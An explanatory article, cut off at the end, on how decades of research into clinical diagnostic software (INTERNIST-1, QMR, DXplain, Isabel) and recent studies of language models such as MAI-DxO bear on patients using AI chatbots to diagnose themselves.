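# What the history of clinical decision support teaches about patients using AI to diagnose themselves

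## What are diagnostic support tools, and what did the clinician add to them?

A diagnostic support tool is a computer program that takes a description of a patient and returns conditions that could explain it. Doctors have had such programs since the 1970s. They are one kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals advice or warnings about a particular patient, such as an alert that two drugs interact. Doctors call the list of possible conditions a differential diagnosis. A doctor who sees a child with a fever and a rash makes this list mentally (probably a virus, possibly measles, rarely something worse) and rules conditions out as they learn more.

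Researchers have studied diagnostic support tools for half a century, and for most of that time the users were doctors. Patients and relatives now type the same questions into chatbots, and it is unclear how much of the old research applies to them. That depends on what the tools are and what the doctors did when using them.

### Programs for doctors

A team at the University of Pittsburgh began work in 1972 on INTERNIST-1, a program for internal medicine. The team wrote a profile of each disease that listed its findings (symptoms, signs and test results) and gave each finding two numbers. The "frequency" measured how often patients with the disease have the finding, and the "evoking strength" measured how strongly the finding suggests the disease. Fever has a high frequency in pneumonia but a low evoking strength, because many other things cause fever. The program added points for findings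 that a disease explained, subtracted points for expected findings that the patient lacked, and ranked the diseases by score. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on personal computers, and the company First Databank sold it from about 1989 until the early 2000s.

Two competing programs date from the mid-1980s. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, used a method similar to INTERNIST-1's and suggested which questions or tests would distinguish between the leading diagnoses. Hospitals and medical schools still subscribe to it, and it now describes 2,690 diseases and 6,175 findings. Iliad, from the University of Utah, covered about 650 diseases and used probabilities for how common each disease is and how often a finding occurs in people with and without it.

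The diagnostic program Isabel is named after Isabel Maude, a three-year-old in England who caught chickenpox in 1999. Her doctors missed two dangerous complications, toxic shock syndrome and necrotising fasciitis (an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin). She survived, and her parents, Jason and Charlotte Maude, worked with Joseph Britto, an intensive-care paediatrician, to build a program that would remind doctors of diagnoses they had not considered. The first version covered children's illnesses, and adult diseases followed in 2006. Earlier programs required a fixed vocabulary, but Isabel let doctors paste in a description in ordinary prose and searched medical texts for diseases that matched.

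All of these tools are differential-diagnosis generators, which take a patient's findings and return a list of possible diagnoses. Researchers usually test them on vignettes, which are written patient cases with a known answer, and report the retrieval rate, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. A program that lists the right diagnosis 28th therefore scores the same as one that lists it first. This is a reasonable way to score a reminder for doctors, who can skim thirty names and spot the one that fits, but it makes much less sense for a list that will be read by a frightened parent, who may not be able to do that.

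### Symptom checkers

A symptom checker is a consumer program that asks about symptoms and returns possible causes, advice on where to seek care, or both. In *A Brief Look at the History and Future of Patient-Facing Symptom Checkers*, Carr traces two of them to aids for professionals. In the 1970s the paediatrician Barton Schmitt watched medical students and residents take after-hours calls from the parents of sick children, and began writing guidelines on what to ask and what to advise. Nurses in American call centres use the current versions. By 2000 Schmitt had a version that parents could use without a nurse, and it grew into the symptom checkers of the company Self Care Decisions.

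Those checkers do triage, which means judging how urgently a person needs care. Sue Riffel, the company's chief executive, says, "We don't try to diagnose." A checker over-triages if it sends a child with a cold to the emergency department, and under-triages if it tells someone having a heart attack to book an appointment for next week.

Isabel's makers had no such reservation. Their 2012 patient version used the same database as the doctors' tool, with adjustments to make it easier to use, but patients now typed in the symptoms and read the list themselves. Carr also describes a 2018 survey of 329 users of the patient version. About 76% wanted to understand what was causing their symptoms, and 33% wanted help deciding whether to seek care in person. The respondents were overwhelmingly female and white and had averaged eight visits to a doctor in the previous year, so they don't represent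 the general public well. Still, later surveys of chatbot users have found the same two wishes in the same order.

### Chatbots and research agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that writes answers to free-form questions. Nobody compiled disease profiles for it. A parent can type "he's been off his food since Tuesday and his eyes look pink" and get several paragraphs back. Some of the answer may be hallucination, which is a statement or citation that is false or unsupported but reads as fact. If a chatbot cites a nonexistent hospital leaflet for a dose of children's paracetamol, the leaflet is a hallucination and the dose may be too.

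In January 2026, OpenAI gave health questions a separate space in ChatGPT, where users could connect their medical records and fitness apps. The launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), includes the sentence "It is not intended for diagnosis or treatment." OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waiting list, then in July began opening the feature to adults across the United States (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). At that point, free users had GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users could use GPT-5.6 Sol. The models change every few months, which makes them harder to study.

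A research agent is an LLM that works over many steps to plan, search, read sources and write a report with citations. Google released one called Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI released one with nearly the same name in February 2025. OpenAI's agent has also been available in its health product since that product launched in January.

Suppose a parent types, "My four-year-old has had a fever for five days and now has a rash and red eyes. What could it be?" The agent may first ask a question or two, for instance about vaccinations. It then drafts a plan, in effect a list of smaller questions: which illnesses cause fever, rash and red eyes at this age, which of them are dangerous, how to tell them apart, and when a child like this needs a doctor. It turns these into search queries and opens some of the results. The model then works from the parent's question and the text of those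 pages.

The agent uses what it has read to choose its next searches. A hospital page about fevers that last five days will probably mention Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can damage the arteries of the heart. The agent may then search for other signs of the disease, which include cracked lips, swollen hands and a swollen gland in the neck. After some minutes and perhaps dozens of pages, it writes the report, which gives a few candidate conditions with the reasons for and against each, advice on urgency, and links to the pages that support its statements.

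### How many people ask

The old programs had few users, because a busy doctor had to notice that they needed help and then stop to ask for it. By contrast, many people already use AI for health questions. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, put the share at 34% in June, counting everyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons.

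Regular use is a little lower but has grown fast. In a separate poll in May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. A West Health–Gallup poll in late 2025 found that about a quarter had done so in the past 30 days (PBS, 2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently but got similar results, so a third of American adults is a safe working figure.

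People use chatbots to diagnose themselves, even though the product announcements advise against it. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 25% of all US adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor.

OpenAI's usage figures are worldwide. In January it counted over 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness, and by July more than 300 million. Its daily figure of 40 million has been misreported. That figure comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), where it refers to ChatGPT users worldwide with healthcare questions of any kind, including insurance. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* described all 40 million as Americans, probably because the subtitle of OpenAI's document is about Americans. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical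 emergencies* (2026) did the same and also attributed the number to ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health could not have had 40 million daily users in January, because a waiting list still kept most people from using it.

The same document includes an OpenAI survey in which three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the past three months. KFF found that only about half that share had done so over a whole year. Independent polls like KFF's are the better guide to how many people use AI this way.

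### The four jobs of the clinician

A doctor using QMR or DXplain stood between the software's output and the decision about the patient. This role, called clinician mediation, consisted of four jobs: choosing which findings to enter, judging the software's list of possible diagnoses, examining and testing the patient, and taking responsibility for the decision. A lay user (a patient, relative or other person without clinical training) can do parts of each.

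Choosing which findings to enter took skill. The early programs accepted only terms from a fixed vocabulary, so a doctor had to translate "he's gone all floppy" into a recognised sign. She also had to leave out irrelevant details, such as an old knee injury, and enter relevant findings that were absent as well as those that were present. When a paediatrician hears that the feverish four-year-old has been ill for five days, she checks the lips and hands because she knows that they matter. The parent may have seen the cracked lips, blamed thirst and never typed them in, and the agent can't discover them by searching. Chatbots have removed the vocabulary problem, and they can do some of the selecting by asking follow-up questions. Parents also know things that no doctor does, such as how the child behaves on an ordinary day. But a lay user can't be relied on to know which detail matters, or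 to mention it without a prompt.

Clinicians judge the list mostly by ruling things out. A doctor who has seen hundreds of viral rashes has a sense of how rarely one turns out to be something else, and notices when a suggestion is absurd. Professionals fail at this too. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, even when the machine is wrong. For example, a doctor suspects a heart attack from a heart tracing, but sees the word "normal" in the computer's printed reading and sends the patient home. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings when many of them prove irrelevant. If a hospital system issues 100 warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 10 of those patients have it, the positive predictive value, or share of warnings that are true, is 10%. After enough false alarms, a nurse may dismiss the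 next one unread.

A lay user can check a chatbot's answer by opening the cited pages, rephrasing the question, or trying a second chatbot, but has no past patients to compare it with. Many users are still confident in their judgment. In KFF's May poll, 69% of people who use AI for health at least monthly felt able to tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, compared with 51% of those who use it occasionally or never. KFF did not test whether respondents could actually do so.

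The gap is widest in examining and testing. A doctor presses on the belly, listens to the chest, sends blood to the laboratory, and returns to the list with new facts. For suspected Kawasaki disease, these include the results of a heart ultrasound. A parent at home can take a temperature, count breaths and photograph a rash. Sometimes a home measurement can change what happens. OpenAI tells of a woman in San Francisco whose mother, in Indonesia, suddenly lost vision, which the family put down to fatigue. ChatGPT's answer warned of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure and went to hospital because of the reading. A company picks such stories because they end well, but this one shows the kind of test a family can run.

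Lay users also have more test results than they used to. In KFF's March poll, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctor's notes. Most of that material exists because a clinician chose to order a particular test, so a parent with a new and puzzling symptom has none to upload.

The clinician also answered for the decision. A doctor who followed QMR into a wrong diagnosis was still responsible for it, with a licence to lose, a written record, and often a follow-up appointment at which the mistake might come to light. A parent can make the decision and will live with the result, but has none of these checks. The software company does not take responsibility for the decision either. OpenAI encourages people to verify important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

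KFF found in March that 58% of those who had used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. These patients see a clinician after the chatbot has already influenced what they think is wrong and how worried they are. Among all adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health and then not followed up with a provider, about twice the share among older adults. Among people who used AI for health advice, 19% said cost was a major reason, and 18% named the lack of a regular provider or of an appointment. Many of those who didn't follow up must have had complaints that needed no doctor, but KFF did not ask how many should have seen one.

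## How accurate were the programs built for doctors, and how do today's models compare?

How much a patient loses by having no clinician depends partly on how accurate the software is. On hard cases, the programs of the 1980s and 1990s included the right diagnosis in their lists about two-thirds of the time. The best current system names it outright about four-fifths of the time, far more often than doctors do on the same cases.

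### How the programs ranked diseases

INTERNIST-1 scored each disease with three numbers. Two of them, frequency and evoking strength, linked a finding to a particular disease. The third, import, belonged to the finding alone and measured how badly it needed an explanation. It ran from 1, for things that healthy people often have, to 5, for findings that the final diagnosis had to account for. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, gave the points that each value was worth:

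| Value | Evoking strength (patient has the finding, disease explains it) | Frequency (disease usually causes the finding, patient lacks it) | Import (patient has the finding, disease doesn't explain it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | – | – |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

A finding that occurs in only one disease (evoking strength 5) earns that disease 80 points, the same total as twenty findings that it rarely causes.

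For example, a man might have jaundice and spider angiomata (small red blood vessels that branch out under the skin) but no weight loss. Two possible diagnoses are alcoholic hepatitis (liver inflammation from drinking) and a gallstone stuck in the bile duct. The values for alcoholic hepatitis below come from its 1982 profile. The gallstone values and the import of spider angiomata are illustrative.

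| Finding | Alcoholic hepatitis | Gallstone in the bile duct |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice, present | evoking strength 1: +4 | evoking strength 2: +10 |
| Spider angiomata, present | evoking strength 2: +10 | not in profile, import 3: −10 |
| Weight loss, absent | frequency 3: −7 | not in profile: 0 |
| Total | +7 | 0 |

The gallstone is the better explanation for the jaundice, but it loses those points again because it doesn't explain the skin.

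INTERNIST-1 accepted a diagnosis only if it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than a single decisive finding could supply, so a lead of seven points was not enough. Two diseases counted as competitors if one of them explained everything that the other did, as alcoholic hepatitis does here. Otherwise the program allowed that the patient might have both. When the scores were close, it asked for more findings, first from the patient's history, then from the physical examination, then from the laboratory. Once it accepted a diagnosis, it could not withdraw it. It set aside the findings that the disease explained and started again on the rest.

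All of these values were expert judgments. Jack Myers, the senior physician on the project, and his students spent 15 person-years profiling more than 500 diseases, using some 3,550 findings. The medical literature rarely contained real frequencies, so they estimated them from what they could find there. Miller and colleagues also acknowledged a flaw in the arithmetic. People with too much bilirubin (the pigment that causes jaundice) in their blood usually have it in their urine too, but the program counted the two findings as separate clues. This tilted the scores towards the most common explanation.

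Iliad used Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients with a certain complaint have disease X, and that some finding occurs in 60% of people with X and 5% of people without it. Then 60 patients with X have the finding, and so do 45 patients without X. A patient with the finding therefore has a 60 in 105 chance of having X, or 57%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have X, the same finding raises the chance to just 11%. INTERNIST-1 had no separate number for how common a disease was, although evoking strength covered some of this, because common diseases are the usual cause of many findings. Bayes' rule requires somebody to supply all those percentages, and for most diseases they were guesses too.

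Isabel's text matching removed the need for hand-set numbers, but the main practical gain was speed. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reports timings from several studies. A case took six minutes or less with Isabel, about half an hour with DXplain, and up to four hours with QMR.

### Tests on hard cases

The first systematic test of INTERNIST-1 used cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* series on conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital. At each conference, an invited expert, the discussant, reasons aloud through a difficult case before a pathologist reveals the answer. Miller's team entered the findings of 19 cases from 1969, which contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-1 got 25 right (58%), counting those it ranked first without being sure. The hospital's own doctors got 28 and the discussants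 35. But the program made only five definite diagnoses of diseases the patients didn't have, compared with eight by the hospital's doctors and eleven by the discussants.

That is a respectable result for a program with such simple arithmetic, though the team had dropped 23 of its original 42 cases because the program's knowledge base lacked at least one major diagnosis. Excluding them was fair in a test of the scoring method, but a doctor with a real patient can't know in advance whether the program covers the disease.

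INTERNIST-1 made some errors that a medical student would avoid. It had no representation of time or anatomy, so it treated "stomach pressed out of place" as the same finding whichever organ was pressing on it. In one patient with pancreatitis, the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, and the program diagnosed a liver tumour. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program wasn't reliable enough for clinical use.

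In 1994 researchers compared the four main commercial programs (DXplain, Iliad, QMR and Meditel). Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 hard cases from real patients, and the researchers entered each case in the vocabulary that each program required. Each program included the correct diagnosis in its list of suggestions in 52% to 71% of cases. Only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant, and the programs missed more than half of the diagnoses that the experts thought reasonable. Yet each program also made about two good suggestions per case that the experts had overlooked. The researchers therefore recommended the programs for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the others.

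Hand-picked puzzles may not resemble the cases a hospital usually sees, so a team in Calgary drew its cases from consecutive admissions to a teaching ward. They screened 1,144 admissions and kept the 154 patients who had arrived with an undiagnosed illness and later received a confirmed diagnosis. Two doctors copied the findings from the charts, leaving out what the admitting physicians had suspected. Two other physicians, who knew QMR but weren't experts in it, each entered all 154 cases independently. QMR's first five suggestions included the right diagnosis in 40% of cases for one physician and 36% for the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

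QMR did well on some patients who would have puzzled many doctors. It ranked thoracic actinomycosis, a rare bacterial infection of the chest, first for a 75-year-old man with a lump on his chest wall. It did poorly when symptoms were vaguer. For a 42-year-old woman with ten days of fever, nausea, headache and lower abdominal pain, it ranked the actual diagnosis, an abscess near the ovary, 156th on a list of more than 200. For a man with diabetes and a bloodstream infection, QMR produced 85 suggestions, all wrong. The Calgary doctors said a clinician would have recognised the signs of infection immediately.

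### Why a longer list scores higher

The woman with the abscess counts as a success if the measure is the retrieval rate, because her diagnosis was on the list. QMR's score in Calgary depended heavily on the measure used. For the same patients, it listed the right diagnosis first in 23% of cases, in the first five in 36% to 40%, and anywhere on the list in 65%. A program that printed QMR's entire catalogue of more than 600 diseases for every patient would be useless, but it would have had a retrieval rate of 89%, because the catalogue contained the right diagnosis for 137 of the 154 patients.

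A retrieval rate has no penalty for wrong suggestions, whereas ordinary measures of accuracy also count false positives. A pregnancy test that came out positive for everybody would catch every pregnancy, but it wouldn't be accurate. In one study QMR averaged 48.5 diagnoses per case, so even if the correct one was always on the list, the user had to discard more than 47 others on average. Isabel's lists were shorter, averaging 13 diagnoses in one study and 30 in another.

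Riches and colleagues pooled the retrieval rates from 28 studies and got an average of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). This average combines very different results, though people often quote it as the accuracy of the old programs. Rates in individual studies ranged from 25% to 98%, and I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 97%. The studies differed in their programs, their patients, the skill of the people typing, and how much of the list the researchers read.

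The pooled rates were 89% for Isabel, 81% for Meditel, 68% for DXplain, 64% for QMR and 62% for Iliad. These figures do not reliably rank the programs, because researchers tested them on different kinds of patients. They tested Isabel largely on children and emergency patients, and QMR mostly on general medical patients. Software makers also paid for some of the studies, and many researchers selected their cases in ways that could bias the results. Only three of the 36 articles in the review involved doctors using a program in real time.

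Seven studies compared the programs directly with people, mostly doctors, and found no reliable difference. So the older software was about as good as clinicians at producing a list that included the correct diagnosis, ignoring the length of the list. Doctors who consulted a program and then revised their own diagnoses improved slightly.

### Language models on the same kind of case

In *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 75 consecutive cases from the same conference series. GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 22% of cases and in its top three in 42%. GPT-3.5 listed twice as many diagnoses (30 against about 15) but had the correct one in its top three in only 24% of cases. GPT-4's first guess was about as accurate as QMR's in Calgary, although the patients were different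 and the conference cases were probably harder.

A year later, the Massachusetts General Hospital laboratory that develops DXplain compared the two kinds of software directly. In *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025) ran DXplain, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 on 36 difficult cases. As far as they could establish, nobody had published these cases, so the LLMs hadn't seen the answers in training. The researchers asked each LLM for at least 25 diagnoses and counted only DXplain's first 25, so no system could gain from a longer list.

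| System | Correct diagnosis in top 25, with laboratory results | Top 25, without laboratory results | Top 5, with laboratory results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DXplain | 26 of 36 (72%) | 20 (56%) | 14 (39%) |
| GPT-4 | 23 (64%) | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 21 (58%) | 14 (39%) | 8 (22%) |

DXplain did best, but with 36 cases none of the differences was statistically significant. The systems often failed on different patients. DXplain had the answer for seven of the 12 cases that GPT-4 missed in every version of the test. Still, two general-purpose models, working from the plain text of the case, came close to a program built on forty years of medical work. The researchers ran the test in the spring of 2024, and both LLMs are now several generations old.

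By 2025 the models were much better at naming the final diagnosis. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 LLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Grok 4, on 29 standard cases presented in stages. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but that they did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. That weakness matters for home use, because the person asking is nearly always at the stage when several explanations are still possible.

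Microsoft designed MAI-DxO to make a model keep those explanations open for longer. The company published its results in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced them in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a single LLM plays five doctors on a panel. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, and another chooses up to three tests per round. A third argues against the leading diagnosis by pointing out findings that it can't explain. INTERNIST-1 used import points for the same purpose. The other two doctors monitor the cost of the tests and check the panel's work.

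One of the test patients had suffered months of falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on a nerve disorder, ordered a string of tests, and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems to the patient's past gastric bypass and the fact that the patient rarely ate fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, and the patient turned out to have scurvy.

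*SDBench*, a public benchmark from Nori, Daswani and colleagues, is closer to real diagnosis than anything the older programs faced. The system being tested starts with only a short summary that doesn't give the answer away. It has to ask questions and order tests, one round at a time, and then commit to a diagnosis. A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case and answers each request. A third grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. The system gets no credit for placing the right disease 28th on a list, so these scores are harder to earn than a retrieval rate.

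On 304 conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time. The physicians in the study were right 36% of the time when they could use textbooks and search the internet. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, adds that physicians without such references scored 22%. On a second set of cases, from the records of patients admitted through an American emergency department, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

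One objection to this comparison is that the physicians were generalists, while hospitals give cases like these to specialists or teams, a point 박 relays from the news site TechCrunch. So 36% is a poor estimate of what a good hospital achieves on them. The emergency cases are a fairer match for a generalist, and there the gap is smaller but still 33 percentage points. Another objection is that the journal's cases are in print, so an LLM may have read some of them. That is much less likely for the emergency cases, since researchers need training and a signed agreement to access those records. MAI-DxO scored almost as well on them.

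The best AI systems now far outscore doctors on difficult written cases. The result doesn't seem to depend on one model. In June 2025 an earlier version of MAI-DxO scored 80% using OpenAI's o3, and the panel arrangement also improved the results of models from the Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families. Newer models will probably do better still. By July 2026 people who opened ChatGPT were already using successors to GPT-5, but without Microsoft's panel of five.

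### Who supplied the findings

In these studies, no patients described their own symptoms to the software. Doctors had examined the patients, ordered tests and written up the results, and then a professional or a script passed this material to the software. The same studies show how much this preparation contributes to accuracy.

The Calgary team compared its results with an earlier test of QMR on 27 of the journal's conference cases. In that test, users entered everything known by the end of the case, including the examination and routine laboratory results, and QMR had the right diagnosis in its top five 93% of the time. In Calgary, physicians entered only what was known when the patient was referred, and the figure was 40% at best. Some of this gap must come from the different patients, but the Calgary doctors attributed it mainly to the difference in the information entered. They also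 noted that doctors want help early, when they have less to enter.

Without laboratory results, GPT-4's score in the DXplain comparison fell from 64% to 42%, and Gemini's from 58% to 39%. The cases still included a clinician's account of the history and physical examination, which a home user would not usually have.

Doctors also find it hard to say which findings matter. For the DXplain comparison, Feldman and colleagues had three physicians mark up each case. When the physicians marked every finding they could see, all three agreed on 91% of them. When they marked only the findings relevant to the diagnosis, all three agreed on 20%, and only one physician had marked half of the findings on the combined list. DXplain did slightly better with all the findings than with the relevant ones, 72% against 64%. This suggests that a patient who tells a chatbot everything may do no worse than one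 who tries to select, though patients can only report what they have noticed.

In Microsoft's test, the software chose what information to gather by asking for it. The gatekeeper answered from a record that doctors wrote, and made up a realistic result if the software ordered a test they had never run. A chatbot can also ask for information, but a parent answering at home has neither the record nor the tests.

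A written test also probably understates what doctors can do with a patient in front of them. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a separate study with a similar result, in which the researchers stressed that the model had worked from text alone. Clinicians also respond to images, sounds and nonverbal cues, such as how ill a child looks.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the Microsoft study was a simulation and did not measure patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real patients there will interact with the system directly, according to 凤凰网.

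## Did doctors diagnose better with the tools in hand?

A program's own score matters less to a patient than whether the program helps the doctor diagnose better. The older programs helped doctors slightly on written cases, but a large trial in emergency departments found no benefit. LLMs have helped more, though so far mainly on written or simulated cases. Doctors who use a strong model still usually score lower than the model does alone.

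### The Greek oracle

Miller and Masarie, two members of the INTERNIST-1 team, argued in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990) that such programs never caught on because early developers had been too ambitious and had built them as oracles. The doctor entered everything known about the patient, waited, and received a verdict without taking part in the reasoning.

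Their alternative was QMR, which left the doctor in charge. A doctor could ask for a ranked list of possible diagnoses or compare two diseases side by side, then use or ignore the results. This design depends on the doctor's ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and researchers spent much of the 1990s studying how well doctors do that.

### Written cases in the 1990s

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf ran the largest of these experiments at three American medical centres (*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, 1999). They recruited 216 people, split equally among faculty physicians, residents and final-year medical students. Each person worked through nine difficult cases from a set of 36 based on real patients. For each case, they wrote a ranked list of possible diagnoses, consulted either QMR or Iliad, and then wrote the list again.

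The correct diagnosis was on 39.5% of the lists before the consultation and 45.4% after it. The lists' quality score rose from 5.7 to 6.1. Students improved more than residents and faculty, and QMR's effect was about twice as large as Iliad's.

The net gain of 115 cases is the difference between 232 cases in which the user added the correct diagnosis after consulting the program and 117 in which the user had it at the start and dropped it. Users therefore lost about one correct diagnosis for every two they gained.

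Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), in *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, looked at when QMR was useful. They gave 108 physicians written cases sorted by difficulty and by how good QMR's information was likely to be. The physicians did better on the cases for which QMR could return better information, which means they weren't simply correcting for the program's failures.

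Riches and colleagues pooled the before-and-after studies, including Friedman's, and found an average improvement of 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.21). That would move a doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

Doctors also have to open the program before it can help them. In one study in the review, clinicians had free access to Isabel, but only 7.9% reported using it more than once a week. In another, researchers assigned students to solve a problem with Isabel, but only 56% used it.

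### A trial in four emergency departments

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested Isabel on real patients in four Swiss emergency departments between June 2022 and June 2023. The trial, known as DDX-BRO, took place under conditions that favored the program. The patients were adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting, or vague complaints such as weakness, all of which have many possible explanations and no well-defined procedure for diagnosis. The researchers excluded people whom another doctor had already diagnosed.

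A nurse entered the patient's details and main symptom into Isabel. The resident (a doctor in specialist training) then took a history, examined the patient, added any findings that seemed relevant, and read Isabel's suggestions before deciding on further tests. Nurses reminded residents to use the program, at least twice if necessary. Residents skipped the program for only 40 of the 559 patients in the Isabel group.

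The researchers randomised departments instead of patients, because installing the software and training the staff affects a whole department. But with only four departments, comparing two that had Isabel with two that didn't would have mostly measured the differences between the hospitals. So each department alternated between periods with and without Isabel, six in all, in random order. This crossover design compares each hospital with itself, but what doctors learn in one period can carry over to the next. A resident who learned from Isabel to consider an unusual cause of abdominal pain may still have remembered it after the program was switched off, which would make the two groups look more alike.

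It is hard to establish whether an emergency diagnosis was right, so the team counted signs that it may have been wrong. A patient had a "diagnostic quality risk" if any of four things happened:

- the patient died within 14 days;
- the patient sought unscheduled medical care within 14 days;
- the diagnosis at follow-up differed from the one made in the emergency department;
- the patient went from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours of arrival.

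The staff who assessed these outcomes didn't know which patients had been diagnosed with Isabel's help. To check the measure, emergency consultants reviewed the full records of 100 patients. They found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the patients with a quality risk and 4% of those without one. The measure therefore reflects diagnostic quality, but the consultants found no diagnostic lapse in nearly half of the patients it flagged.

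| Outcome | With Isabel | Without Isabel | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four signs | 100 of 559 (18%) | 119 of 645 (18%) | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Diagnosis changed | 41 of 556 (7%) | 60 of 640 (9%) | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 67 of 559 (12%) | 68 of 645 (11%) | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 55 of 559 (10%) | 42 of 645 (7%) | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.45) |

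An odds ratio below 1 favours Isabel. The main result, in the top row, shows almost no difference between the groups. Costs and time in the emergency department were also about the same.

Two of the smaller results look more interesting, one against Isabel and one in its favor. Patients in the Isabel group were more likely to seek unscheduled care in the first week. Among women, the diagnosis changed in 7% of cases with Isabel and 13% without it, while men showed no benefit. Hautz and colleagues treat the finding about women as a hypothesis for other studies to test. That seems right for both results, since a trial with this many comparisons will usually produce one or two striking differences by chance.

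DDX-BRO could still have missed a useful benefit. The team calculated that 1,184 patients would give them an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the main outcome from 12% to 7%, which is a large effect to expect from a list of suggestions. If 18% of patients have a quality risk without Isabel, the confidence interval is compatible with a rate of about 14% to 23% with it.

The loose outcome measure makes small benefits even harder to see. About 18 in every hundred patients had a quality risk, and the record review suggests that about ten of those 18 had a missed diagnostic opportunity. If Isabel had prevented two of those ten, the main outcome would have fallen by only two percentage points, and the trial would probably not have detected it.

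Even so, Isabel did less than might be expected of a program that includes the right diagnosis in 89% of its lists. Hautz and colleagues point out that only mistakes in reasoning are possible in a written case. In an emergency department, information arrives piece by piece, and the resident is looking after several patients at once and is repeatedly interrupted. A list of diseases doesn't help with these problems. Residents in the trial also discussed every patient with a consultant, so Isabel had to improve on the judgment of two doctors.

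Two earlier trials of general-purpose software in outpatient care, which Hautz and colleagues summarise, found no improvement in diagnosis. A Belgian trial with 10,663 patients tested a program that suggested laboratory tests, and an American trial with about 1,900 patients tested one that guided both diagnosis and treatment.

### Doctors with language models

The first well-known trial of an LLM was also disappointing. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work on up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All of them could use conventional resources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

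These percentages reflect more than whether the diagnosis was correct, because graders also gave marks for plausible alternatives, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. A model that lists every relevant finding probably earns marks that a hurried doctor misses. Still, the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a system that scored far higher than they did. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because later trials have found clear gains.

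In *From tool to teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and marking scheme to test whether a better way of working with the model would help doctors. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case independently, then list where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. Some of the 70 doctors saw the model's opinion before forming their own, and the others saw it afterwards.

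Other trials changed the model or the task:

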